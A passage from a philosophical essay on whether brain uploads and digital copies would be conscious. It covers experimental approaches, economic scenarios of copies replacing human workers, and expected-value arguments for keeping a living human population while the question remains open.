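A more basic difficulty is that disabling neurons that really were silent wouldn't change the signals reaching the rest of the brain, so the person would describe the area the same way. A task that made the neurons fire might reveal a difference, but then neural activity would no longer match between the two conditions.

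A positive result wouldn't settle the question for uploads either, because functionalists such as Chalmers, and Kanai and Ma, could also expect a change in experience. They think the brain's organisation includes what each part *would* do in other circumstances, so disabling a neuron changes that organisation.

### Checking for warm blood across species

The experiments described so far change something within one kind of animal. Jonathan Birch proposes comparing species instead. Christian de Weerd explains and criticises the method in a report on biological naturalism for the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

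If some biological property is necessary for consciousness, every conscious animal must have it. Researchers should then find the property in animals that show signs of consciousness, provided those signs do not depend on the theory under test.

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thinks that consciousness requires warm blood, which makes a good test case. Birch's signs include trace conditioning, in which an animal learns to link two events separated by a gap. Others are connecting information from different senses, and quickly adjusting when the rewarded choice changes. The possible findings are:

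| | Shows the signs | Does not show them |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-blooded | Fits Humphrey's view | Fits, because warm blood may not be enough by itself |
| Cold-blooded | Counts against it | Fits |

Only cold-blooded animals that show signs of consciousness can count against Humphrey's view, so researchers should look for them. Goldfish and fruit flies, both cold-blooded, can learn to link events separated by a gap in time. On Birch's method, this is evidence against the view, and finding more cold-blooded animals with several of the signs would be stronger evidence.

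Humphrey can reply that these are the wrong signs. He thinks a better sign is whether an animal seeks out sensations for their own sake. De Weerd sees disagreement over signs as a general problem. Functionalists usually choose their signs from laboratory studies of people, while some biological naturalists prefer signs based on evolution. The method is neutral only if both sides accept the same signs before they look at the animals.

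A good match across thousands of species would also be weaker evidence than it might appear. Mammals and birds evolved warm blood separately, but most species in each group inherited it, so these species may provide only a couple of independent cases.

Comparing animals can't show whether consciousness depends on metabolism, because every animal has a metabolism, including those that show no signs of consciousness. Electric fields are easier to test this way, since the fatty insulation around nerve fibres reduces their effects more in some animals than in others.

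According to de Weerd, Birch thinks that if the testable properties all fail, falling back on metabolism would be "a rather desperate, last-ditch attempt" to save biological naturalism. De Weerd finds this unfair to people like Godfrey-Smith, who had reasons to think metabolism was important before anyone ran such tests. This reply defends their motives, but they still need some other way to show that metabolism is important.

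### Why evidence from brains might not apply to machines

Even if Birch's method had succeeded and every animal with signs of consciousness had turned out to be warm-blooded, it would not follow that a copy needs warm blood. Humphrey himself says warmth matters because it makes nerves conduct faster, recover sooner after firing and behave more predictably, which keeps certain feedback loops stable. A computer could be fast and stable without being warm like an animal. De Weerd uses this example to argue that we need to explain a correlation before applying it to machines.

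The philosopher Tom McClelland doubts that we can get the kind of explanation we need. He distinguishes a shallow explanation, which identifies the physical processes that go with consciousness, from a deep one, which makes it intelligible why they do. As de Weerd presents it, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Research on living brains gives us, at best, a shallow explanation of consciousness.
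2. A shallow explanation supports conclusions about other living things.
3. It does not tell us whether the same processes would produce consciousness in something that isn't alive.
4. So without a deep explanation, we should be agnostic about conscious machines.

Suppose a global workspace is enough for consciousness under one theory, while another theory also requires metabolism. Every working brain that anyone has studied has both, so the two theories predict the same result in every experiment on these brains. By Bayes' rule, none of those results can change the odds between the theories. But an upload with a workspace and no metabolism would be conscious under the first theory and unconscious under the second.

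Some people would prefer the first theory because it is simpler. A biological naturalist can answer that generalising from the known cases only to other living things is just as simple. Simplicity may reasonably influence what someone believes, but it is a weak basis for deciding that a copy of a person has experiences.

Birch replies that the debate looks stuck because biological naturalists have only begun to turn their ideas into testable claims, and that with enough work researchers could shorten the list of properties that might be necessary for consciousness. This seems right for properties that vary among animals, such as warm blood and electric fields. But since all animals metabolize, it doesn't help with metabolism, which every digital copy leaves out.

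De Weerd thinks it is too early for agnosticism and suggests an approach that does not require a deep explanation. A biological naturalist would have to show that some biological property explains a feature of experience, and that no experience could exist without that feature. A machine that lacked the property and anything similar to it would then have no experiences.

Milinkovic and Aru have tried to do this for unity, the way a person's sights, sounds and thoughts belong to a single experience. They argue that events at small and large scales in the brain constantly shape one another and cannot be separated, which helps explain why experience is unified. Digital computers separate the scales, so they would lack unity and therefore consciousness.

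De Weerd points out that the last step assumes that every possible experience is unified, which is controversial. If that assumption is false, a digital upload might have experiences that don't fit together into a whole. The upload would then be conscious, but the uploading would have failed. It might talk like the original person while its pains and pleasures occurred separately, and de Weerd sees no reason why separate pains should matter less.

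McClelland accepts that agnostics may be able to find out whether a machine has states that are good or bad for it without knowing whether it is conscious. A being can suffer only if it has such states, so finding none in a simple program could be reassuring. This would not help with an accurate upload, which would have states that play the same roles as the person's pleasures and pains. We would still need to know whether it felt them.

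Chandaria and colleagues are more optimistic. They separate the hard problem of what consciousness is from the mapping problem of which kinds of organisation go with which experiences. Dualists and materialists could work on the mapping together, because they can agree that people see red when certain things happen in the brain even if they disagree about what seeing red ultimately is. This approach excludes only views on which there is no mapping to discover.

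It is sensible to set the hard problem aside, so McClelland may be asking for more than we need. A reliable mapping that covered machines would be enough, even if nobody understood why it held. But researchers can build the mapping only from cases in which they already know something about the experience. Nearly all of these cases involve living people, who have the organisation, the chemistry and the metabolism. To extend the mapping to a copy, researchers would have to decide which of these was responsible for the experience, so McClelland's difficulty remains.

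Some biological naturalists therefore attempt a deep explanation. Godfrey-Smith thinks the gap between brains and experience looks wide partly because people describe brains as computers and leave out most of what living matter does. He wants to explain how an animal comes to have a point of view, and thinks metabolism and large-scale brain activity would help explain this. Humphrey wants to explain how brains give people the idea that experience is private and unlike anything physical.

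Builders could use a successful explanation of either kind to decide what to include in a brain copy. But it might explain something slightly different from experience, such as how an organism keeps track of itself or why people find consciousness mysterious. Neuroscience may therefore remain unable to explain why a process produces experience, even if it eventually describes everything the process does.

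### Replacing one part and switching back

Replacing part of a brain with a device could separate processes that always occur together in living brains. The device could reproduce a small region's firing without its metabolism, or it could also reproduce the metabolism's effects on firing without the chemistry. Researchers could then compare several versions of the device, each leaving out one more process than the last.

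A computer could switch between the device and the living tissue in random order, with neither the patient nor the doctors knowing which was active. If the patient correctly identified the active one in all 20 trials, luck would be a poor explanation, since someone guessing would do this less than once in a million attempts. The device must then have left out something that affects the patient's judgements, and its builders could restore the missing processes one at a time until the patient could no longer tell the difference.

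If the patient could only guess, the device would be doing everything the rest of the brain needed for such judgements but, as with other replacement tests, this wouldn't show that the experience had stayed the same. These trials are therefore better for finding harmful omissions than for proving an omission harmless.

Patients' reports would be more useful if researchers had a good explanation to test. Suppose a theory implied that leaving out electric fields would make a visual scene fall apart into separate colours and shapes, while leaving out a certain chemical would change nothing. If patients who had never heard of the theory described exactly this, and recovered when the fields returned, researchers would have a good reason to trust the theory about fields. To trust it about the chemical too, where patients report no change, they would still have to assume that the theory is right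 about experience as well as about reports.

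## Deciding whether to replace people while the question is open

Research on living brains may take decades to show which chemical and physical details a copy can leave out and still be conscious, and it may never show this for metabolism. Engineers could learn to copy people long before then. Employers, patients and families would have to decide whether to use copies without knowing if the copies feel anything. Together, their decisions could lead to copies replacing humanity without anyone intending it.

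### Cheap copied workers

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson described one way this could start. Suppose engineers can copy a brain before anyone can program an equally capable AI, and a skilled contract lawyer is uploaded. Somebody offers to pay for a second copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy would earn enough to make its life worth living. The copy doesn't need a childhood or a law degree, so it can start work at once and pay back a loan for its hardware. As long as lawyers earn more than the lowest income she would accept, she has reason to agree to more copies. Even if only a few uploads think this way, wages in the profession soon fall to about the lowest that any of them will accept, and many contract lawyers are copies of the same person.

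Nobody in Hanson's scenario wants to get rid of human beings. He expects total wealth to grow, so people with investments could stop working and still get richer. But their descendants would make up a shrinking share of the population. In his later book, *The Age of Em*, humans live comfortably on the margins of a society of "ems", or emulated people, who work most of the time for wages close to subsistence.

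Hanson's scenario requires only that the copies work well. He wrote in 1994 that some people would doubt whether an upload felt anything, but that many others would believe it did because it would have to act that way. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's later book for Econlib (2016), complained that Hanson sets the question aside while tacitly assuming that ems are conscious. In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan argued that preferring a world with trillions of AIs and no humans "could well be the greatest normative error ever made" if the AIs only simulate feelings.

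Hanson's scenario depends on brain emulation arriving before human-level AI, but AI has so far advanced much faster than emulation. If that continues, employers will have less reason to copy workers, and people may upload mainly to avoid dying. Competition could still affect what kind of copies people become.

### What competition could remove

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom suggests that human minds may be an efficient way to organise intelligence only because of the limits of biological brains. On computers, it might be more efficient to split mental work among specialised modules that together are nothing like a person. He imagines "a Disneyland with no children", a society more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today in which nobody is conscious.

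Competition could produce this result only if something without experience can do the same work at least as cheaply. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think intelligence probably doesn't require consciousness, as they explain in *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If any system that can do a person's work necessarily has experience, competition can't remove it.

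Brain copies would be under pressure to drop detail, because detail costs money. Suppose a detailed copy costs $10 an hour to run, while a version without simulated metabolism does the same job for $4. By Hanson's reasoning, wages could fall towards $4, and the detailed copy could no longer pay for its own computer. He expects copies to give up "frills" that do not make them more productive in the long run. Experience would be one of these frills if it depended on detail that had no effect on work.

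Employers would notice some omissions in brain copies. Hanson expects early copies that lack important details, such as how hormones regulate emotion, to go mad or attempt suicide, and nobody would want to hire more of them. But if an omission removed only conscious experience, the copy would behave normally and employers would not notice.

In *Consciousness and Competition*, a 2025 Forethought interview, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that time off can make workers more productive, but a company that could build digital minds with no need for rest would stop offering it. He worries that enough competition for power could remove joy, love and consciousness in the same way.

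Most people might foresee this and object. But a group that cared only about growth could expand faster than one that used some of its resources for enjoyment. The two groups might also fail to reach a deal, because the first would not mind the waste and suffering that the second wanted to prevent. Carlsmith thinks people could cooperate to stop such groups from gaining power, but he is disturbed by how much competition they might have to restrict.

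### When friends and relatives have silicon parts

Chalmers expects people to stop doubting that their friends and relatives with silicon parts are conscious once they see them behave normally. He predicts that as the replacements become more extensive, most people will accept full uploads too, and suspecting uploads of being zombies will seem like suspecting the same of people of a different ethnicity or gender. He allows that the process could still turn everyone into zombies.

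This is plausible as a prediction about public opinion. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects uploads to make people laugh and cry, and to get angry with anyone who doubts that they are conscious. Nicholas Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, answers that John Searle would expect the same behaviour from machines that feel nothing. The comparison with ethnicity also overlooks the fact that people of all ethnicities have living human brains, whereas an upload lacks the things that biological naturalists think experience may require.

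If the public agreed that uploads were conscious because of how they behave, that agreement would be no better evidence than the behaviour itself, but it could still settle policy. Once many voters had an uploaded parent or child, a politician might find it hard to defend funding research into whether those relatives felt anything.

Surveys of attitudes to uploading can also leave this doubt out. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* used a story in which tiny robots replace a researcher's neurons one at a time and copy his brain's functions to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the machine. Someone who approves of this procedure is approving of an upload that works, and might answer differently if the story left open whether anybody woke up.

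### Does a life need experience to have value?

Caplan and Bostrom hold that nobody's life can go well in a world without experience. This is easiest to accept for pleasure and pain. A copy that screams but feels nothing is not suffering, and nobody enjoys a concert that nobody hears. Chalmers is slightly more cautious, writing that life without consciousness would have "greatly diminished meaning and value", which allows that it might have some.

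Some philosophers think a being can matter morally without having experiences. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* cites several of them, including Peter Carruthers and Shelly Kagan. They base moral standing on mental features such as certain desires or agency (the ability to set and pursue goals).

An unconscious copy of a novelist might work on a book for ten years, planning chapters, turning down other work and wanting to finish. Burning the manuscript could wrong the copy if frustrating a desire is enough to harm someone, even though the copy would feel no disappointment. People can apparently be harmed by things they never feel. Most of us, for example, would rather not be betrayed by a friend, even if we would never find out. If the betrayal is bad because it frustrates a desire, burning the manuscript might be bad for the copy for the same reason.

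But everyone we can imagine being betrayed in this way is conscious. Perhaps frustrating a desire is bad only for someone who also has experiences. If so, we can't conclude anything about the copy from the example.

Even if agency is enough for moral standing, replacing people with unconscious copies could be a terrible loss. Most people want to go on seeing their children and tasting their food, and would not be satisfied to know that their projects would continue without them. Anyone who thinks desires matter has to count the desire to keep having these experiences too.

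Derek Shiller argues for replacing humanity on purpose. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) makes roughly this argument:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds with every feature that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human problems such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
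3. If people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively small cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Resources are limited, and artificial beings could use them to live much better lives than humans do.
5. So people should let humanity die out and leave its resources to these successors.

Shiller thinks people could be replaced gradually, with each generation having fewer children. He does not want anyone to be forced into this or to kill themselves. He defends the third step by comparing it with climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the lives of future generations for a small benefit today, even if different people would exist as a result. He sees no good reason to care about avoiding worse future lives but not about creating better ones. When critics say that humans add diversity to the world, he replies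 that artificial beings could be more varied, and that a token number of humans could remain.

He claims that value doesn't require human beings, but he assumes from the start that the successors can be conscious, so he doesn't claim that value can exist without experience. He says he cannot properly defend this assumption in the paper. He also calls it "a very reasonable stance" to think that artificial minds are impossible, or that we could never know whether we had made one. If well-being requires experience and the successors have none, the third step becomes an argument against replacement, because future generations would have no well-being.

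### What illusionists make of the worry

Illusionists deny that anyone has consciousness as philosophers usually describe it. They accept that people see colours and suffer pain, but think that only physical processes are involved, which the brain misrepresents as private inner qualities that no physical description could capture. Daniel Dennett, a leading defender of views like this, concluded that the idea of phenomenal consciousness makes no sense.

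Illusionists think an accurate copy cannot lose the special inner quality of pain, because the original person never had it. In their view, the person had processes that detect damage, draw attention and produce the belief that pain has an indescribable feel. If the copy has those processes too, it has everything that the person's pain involved.

Illusionists have reason to worry about some copies. They presumably think pain is bad because of what the processes behind it do, and a copy trained on somebody's letters and videos could complain convincingly without having those processes. A brain copy that left out an important chemical might have altered versions of them. But researchers could in principle find these physical differences, so an illusionist has no reason to fear that a perfect copy would be unconscious in some hidden way.

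Agar thinks Dennett's arguments can make someone more confident about uploading without removing all doubt. Suppose a person thinks illusionism has a 20% chance of being true. They are sure that an accurate copy would have everything that matters if illusionism is true, and think it has a 50% chance of doing so if illusionism is false. The overall chance that the copy has everything that matters is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

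### One person's decision

Let p be the chance that copies of a certain design are conscious, U the value to someone of life as a conscious copy, and B the value of staying biological. If an unconscious copy is worth nothing to the person, uploading is worth p × U on average. It is the better choice when

pU > B, or equivalently p > B/U.

The answer depends heavily on what the person would be giving up. This table measures value in years of good life, with figures chosen for illustration:

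| Person | B | U | Uploading is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dying, with six months left | 0.5 | 50 | 1% |
| Healthy, with 40 years left | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Healthy, after medicine has nearly stopped ageing | 1,000 | 1,200 | 83% |

Agar thinks people who can upload will probably be in the last position. He relies on the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's idea that medicine could eventually add years to people's lives faster than they use them up. Uploading requires a nearly complete understanding of the brain, so Agar expects life extension to come first. He accepts that uploading could be rational for some terminally ill people if it comes first instead.

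Agar calls his argument Searle's Wager, after Pascal's argument for betting that God exists. Suppose someone is 80% sure that computers can think. They could defend this view confidently in a debate, but Agar thinks the remaining 20% doubt makes uploading irrational. By the formula, uploading is irrational only if U is less than 1.25 times B, so he has to show that life as a conscious upload would not be much better than the best biological life.

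Agar has two main reasons for thinking so. First, modest improvements to a living brain might give people most of what they want. In the same way, most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million, because the first million satisfies so many of their desires. Second, he suspects that a mind millions of times more powerful might stop caring about its own children, which few parents would choose.

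These are good reasons to be wary of Kurzweil's promises, but they don't show that U is always below 1.25 times B. Someone who expected an upload to live twice as long, with the same loves and interests, could reasonably accept a 20% risk.

The philosopher Neil Levy objects in *Searle's Wager* that people can't follow a rule against doing anything that might kill them, because too many actions might. John Danaher repeats the point in his summary of the debate on Philosophical Disquisitions (2014). This is a good objection to a wager based on any possibility of death, however small. But Agar also says in his article that a tiny probability would not be enough, which is why he needs the 20%.

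Danaher's own formula for the wager, in an article for IEET, gives each combination of choice and outcome a separate value, which is useful for people who think an unconscious copy's life has some value, V. For them, uploading is worthwhile when pU + (1 − p)V is greater than B. If V is 20 in the second row of the table, p has to exceed only 25%, instead of 40%, for uploading to be worthwhile.

### A whole population's decision

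If surgeons make a fatal mistake in one operation in ten, a thousand operations will kill about 100 people. The risk that a copy is unconscious is different, because it depends mostly on the design. If one accurate copy feels nothing because it lacks metabolism, every other copy of that design probably feels nothing too. If a design has a 90% chance of working and a thousand people are replaced, there is a 90% chance that they all keep their experiences and a 10% chance that none of them do.

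Suppose a biological life is worth 1 and a conscious copy's life is worth 2:

| Choice | If copies are conscious (90%) | If they are unconscious (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 upload | 2,000 | 0 | 1,800 |
| 900 upload and 100 stay biological | 1,900 | 100 | 1,720 |
| Nobody uploads | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Uploading everyone has the highest average value, but the table covers only one generation. If the copies turned out to be unconscious, the 100 people who stayed biological could still have conscious descendants. Let F be the value of all those future lives. Uploading everyone creates a 10% risk of losing F, an average loss of 0.1F, while keeping 100 people biological lowers the average by 80. Keeping them biological is therefore better if F is greater than 800, which is less than the value of the thousand people alive now.

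The same reasoning applies to Shiller's proposal. If artificial lives were 20 times as good as human ones, replacing people would have the higher expected value even if the successors had only a 6% chance of being conscious. But keeping a small living population would sacrifice little of that value, and it would prevent the worst outcome, in which unconscious successors replace everyone. Shiller would keep a few humans for the sake of diversity, but a better reason to keep them is that he might be wrong about consciousness.

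Using several designs would also spread the risk. If one type of computer could not support experience, copies on another might still be conscious. But if experience requires life, no copy on a nonliving design would be conscious, so protecting against that possibility requires keeping some living people.

The shared risk also makes research more valuable, because one answer would serve everybody. In the example, people who learned the truth before deciding would upload only if uploading worked, which would raise the average from 1,800 to 1,900. If p were 0.6, the average would rise from 1,200 to 1,600. If the research had only a one-in-ten chance of finding an answer, that expected gain of 400 would shrink to 40, before subtracting any losses from the delay.

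One drawback of waiting is that some people would die before the question was settled. People who are already dying need less evidence than everyone else, because they have much less to lose. But letting them upload first wouldn't show whether the procedure is safe, as an ordinary medical trial might, because the volunteers would say they felt fine even if it had ended their experience.

Hanson also argues against delay because he expects it to make the change more sudden and less equal. Computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians blocked uploading, so the first uploads could run faster and make more copies of themselves once it began. A ban in one country might also move the work to another. These are good objections to a simple ban, but not to keeping a living population or funding research while uploading goes ahead.

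### Treating conscious copies as things

People who doubted that copies were conscious might treat them terribly. Hanson warns that thieves could steal one copy of someone and force millions of duplicates to work as slaves. Torture would leave no physical evidence. Even law-abiding employers might create a copy for one short task and then delete it, as happens to most copies in *The Age of Em*. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, describes switching off such a copy as "in a sense killing a person".

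Wrongly treating copies as unconscious is a serious error even when the chance of consciousness is low, because the copies would probably all be conscious or all be unconscious. If a company mistreats a million copies that each have a 10% chance of being conscious, there is a 10% chance that it has about a million victims.

The danger also affects the decision to upload. Suppose a dying person expects an 80% chance of a good life as a copy, worth 50, and a 20% chance of slavery, worth −300. If the copy is conscious, U averages 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 300 = −20, so greater confidence that copies are conscious would make uploading a worse choice for this person.

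In a comment on Econlib (2016), Hanson accused Caplan of caring only about creatures made of the right atoms, calling this "a bizarrely numerological moral theory". The charge is unfair to biological naturalists, who usually care about what living matter does rather than which atoms it contains. But it is a reasonable warning to anyone who dismisses copies just because they are made of something else.

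In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) imagine a single power supply that can support either an AI begging for its life or an incubator holding a premature baby. They would unplug the AI, because they think only living things can have experiences. In their view, the real moral issue is "avoiding transforming humans into zombies".

Their choice is right even if the AI has some chance of being conscious, because the baby is much more likely to be. But the example shows only that the baby should come first, not that unplugging the AI would be harmless if nobody else needed the power.

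A government could ban cruelty to copies long before it accepted them as substitutes for people, because the two decisions require different levels of confidence that copies are conscious. A 10% chance that they are is a good reason not to torture them, since we usually lose little by leaving them alone, but it is a poor reason to replace everyone with them.

Political rights are harder to settle because copies are easy to make. One participant in the 2013 LessWrong discussion said they would respect a copy that behaved like a human, but wanted careful rules about when copies could vote, since manufacturers could otherwise create voters. Hanson thinks keeping copies apart or treating them as property would make revolt more likely, and recommends letting them live, work and trade among ordinary people. This might prevent a revolt, but if copies gained most of the votes and wealth, living people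 would need firm legal protection to remain as a safeguard in case the copies were unconscious.

### Policies that leave room for error

A patient can't change their mind after a scan that destroys their brain. Copying without destroying the brain would be much safer, because the original person would still be alive if the copy were unconscious. But no scanner that could do this is in prospect, so a ban on destructive uploading would exclude the only method likely to be available for some time. An exception for dying people would reduce this drawback.

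Keeping the original alive doesn't prevent other kinds of replacement. Agar doubts that ordinary people could keep a stable relationship with uploads whose abilities kept growing. The original might also lose their job to the copy, or decide not to have children because the copy would carry on the family. Limiting how many copies each person could make would slow this replacement more than a rule about scanning would.

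Reversible replacement would let a patient go back after each step. Agar imagines surgeons removing the part of the brain that does arithmetic, preserving it perfectly and installing an electronic substitute. If the patient reported a loss, the surgeons could put the tissue back. However, as in Schneider's chip test, the patient might never notice a loss. Agar compares such a patient to someone with Alzheimer's disease who doesn't know that an assistant is supplying the names they forget.

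Being able to reverse a replacement is still useful if evidence might come from somewhere other than the patient. Suppose a hospital stored the removed tissue for 30 years, and during that time researchers found good evidence that electric fields were necessary for experience. The patient could then choose to have the tissue back, even if they had never noticed a problem. The hospital would have to keep the tissue healthy for that long, and surgeons would have to reconnect it to a brain that had since changed.

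For people who had already uploaded, builders could preserve what the copy left out by keeping spare tissue, measurements of its chemistry and recordings of the living brain, along with the original scan. If the copy turned out to be unconscious, they could try to repair it, although this would not restore the years in which it had felt nothing. They could add a missing neuromodulator to the model, or move the model to different hardware if the computer was the problem. On a view like Anil Seth's, however, only a living brain might be enough, and the stored information would be useful only if someone could grow one from it.

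Storage could also protect humanity as a whole. A reader of Caplan's review suggested that people could hardly go extinct once ems existed, because ems could build sperm and egg cells from a recorded human genome. But the ems would have to want to do this. Unconscious copies would have the same beliefs about themselves as people do, so most would be sure they were already conscious and might see no need to bring humans back. The plan would therefore be much safer if living people were in charge and had enough land and money to carry it out without the copies' permission.
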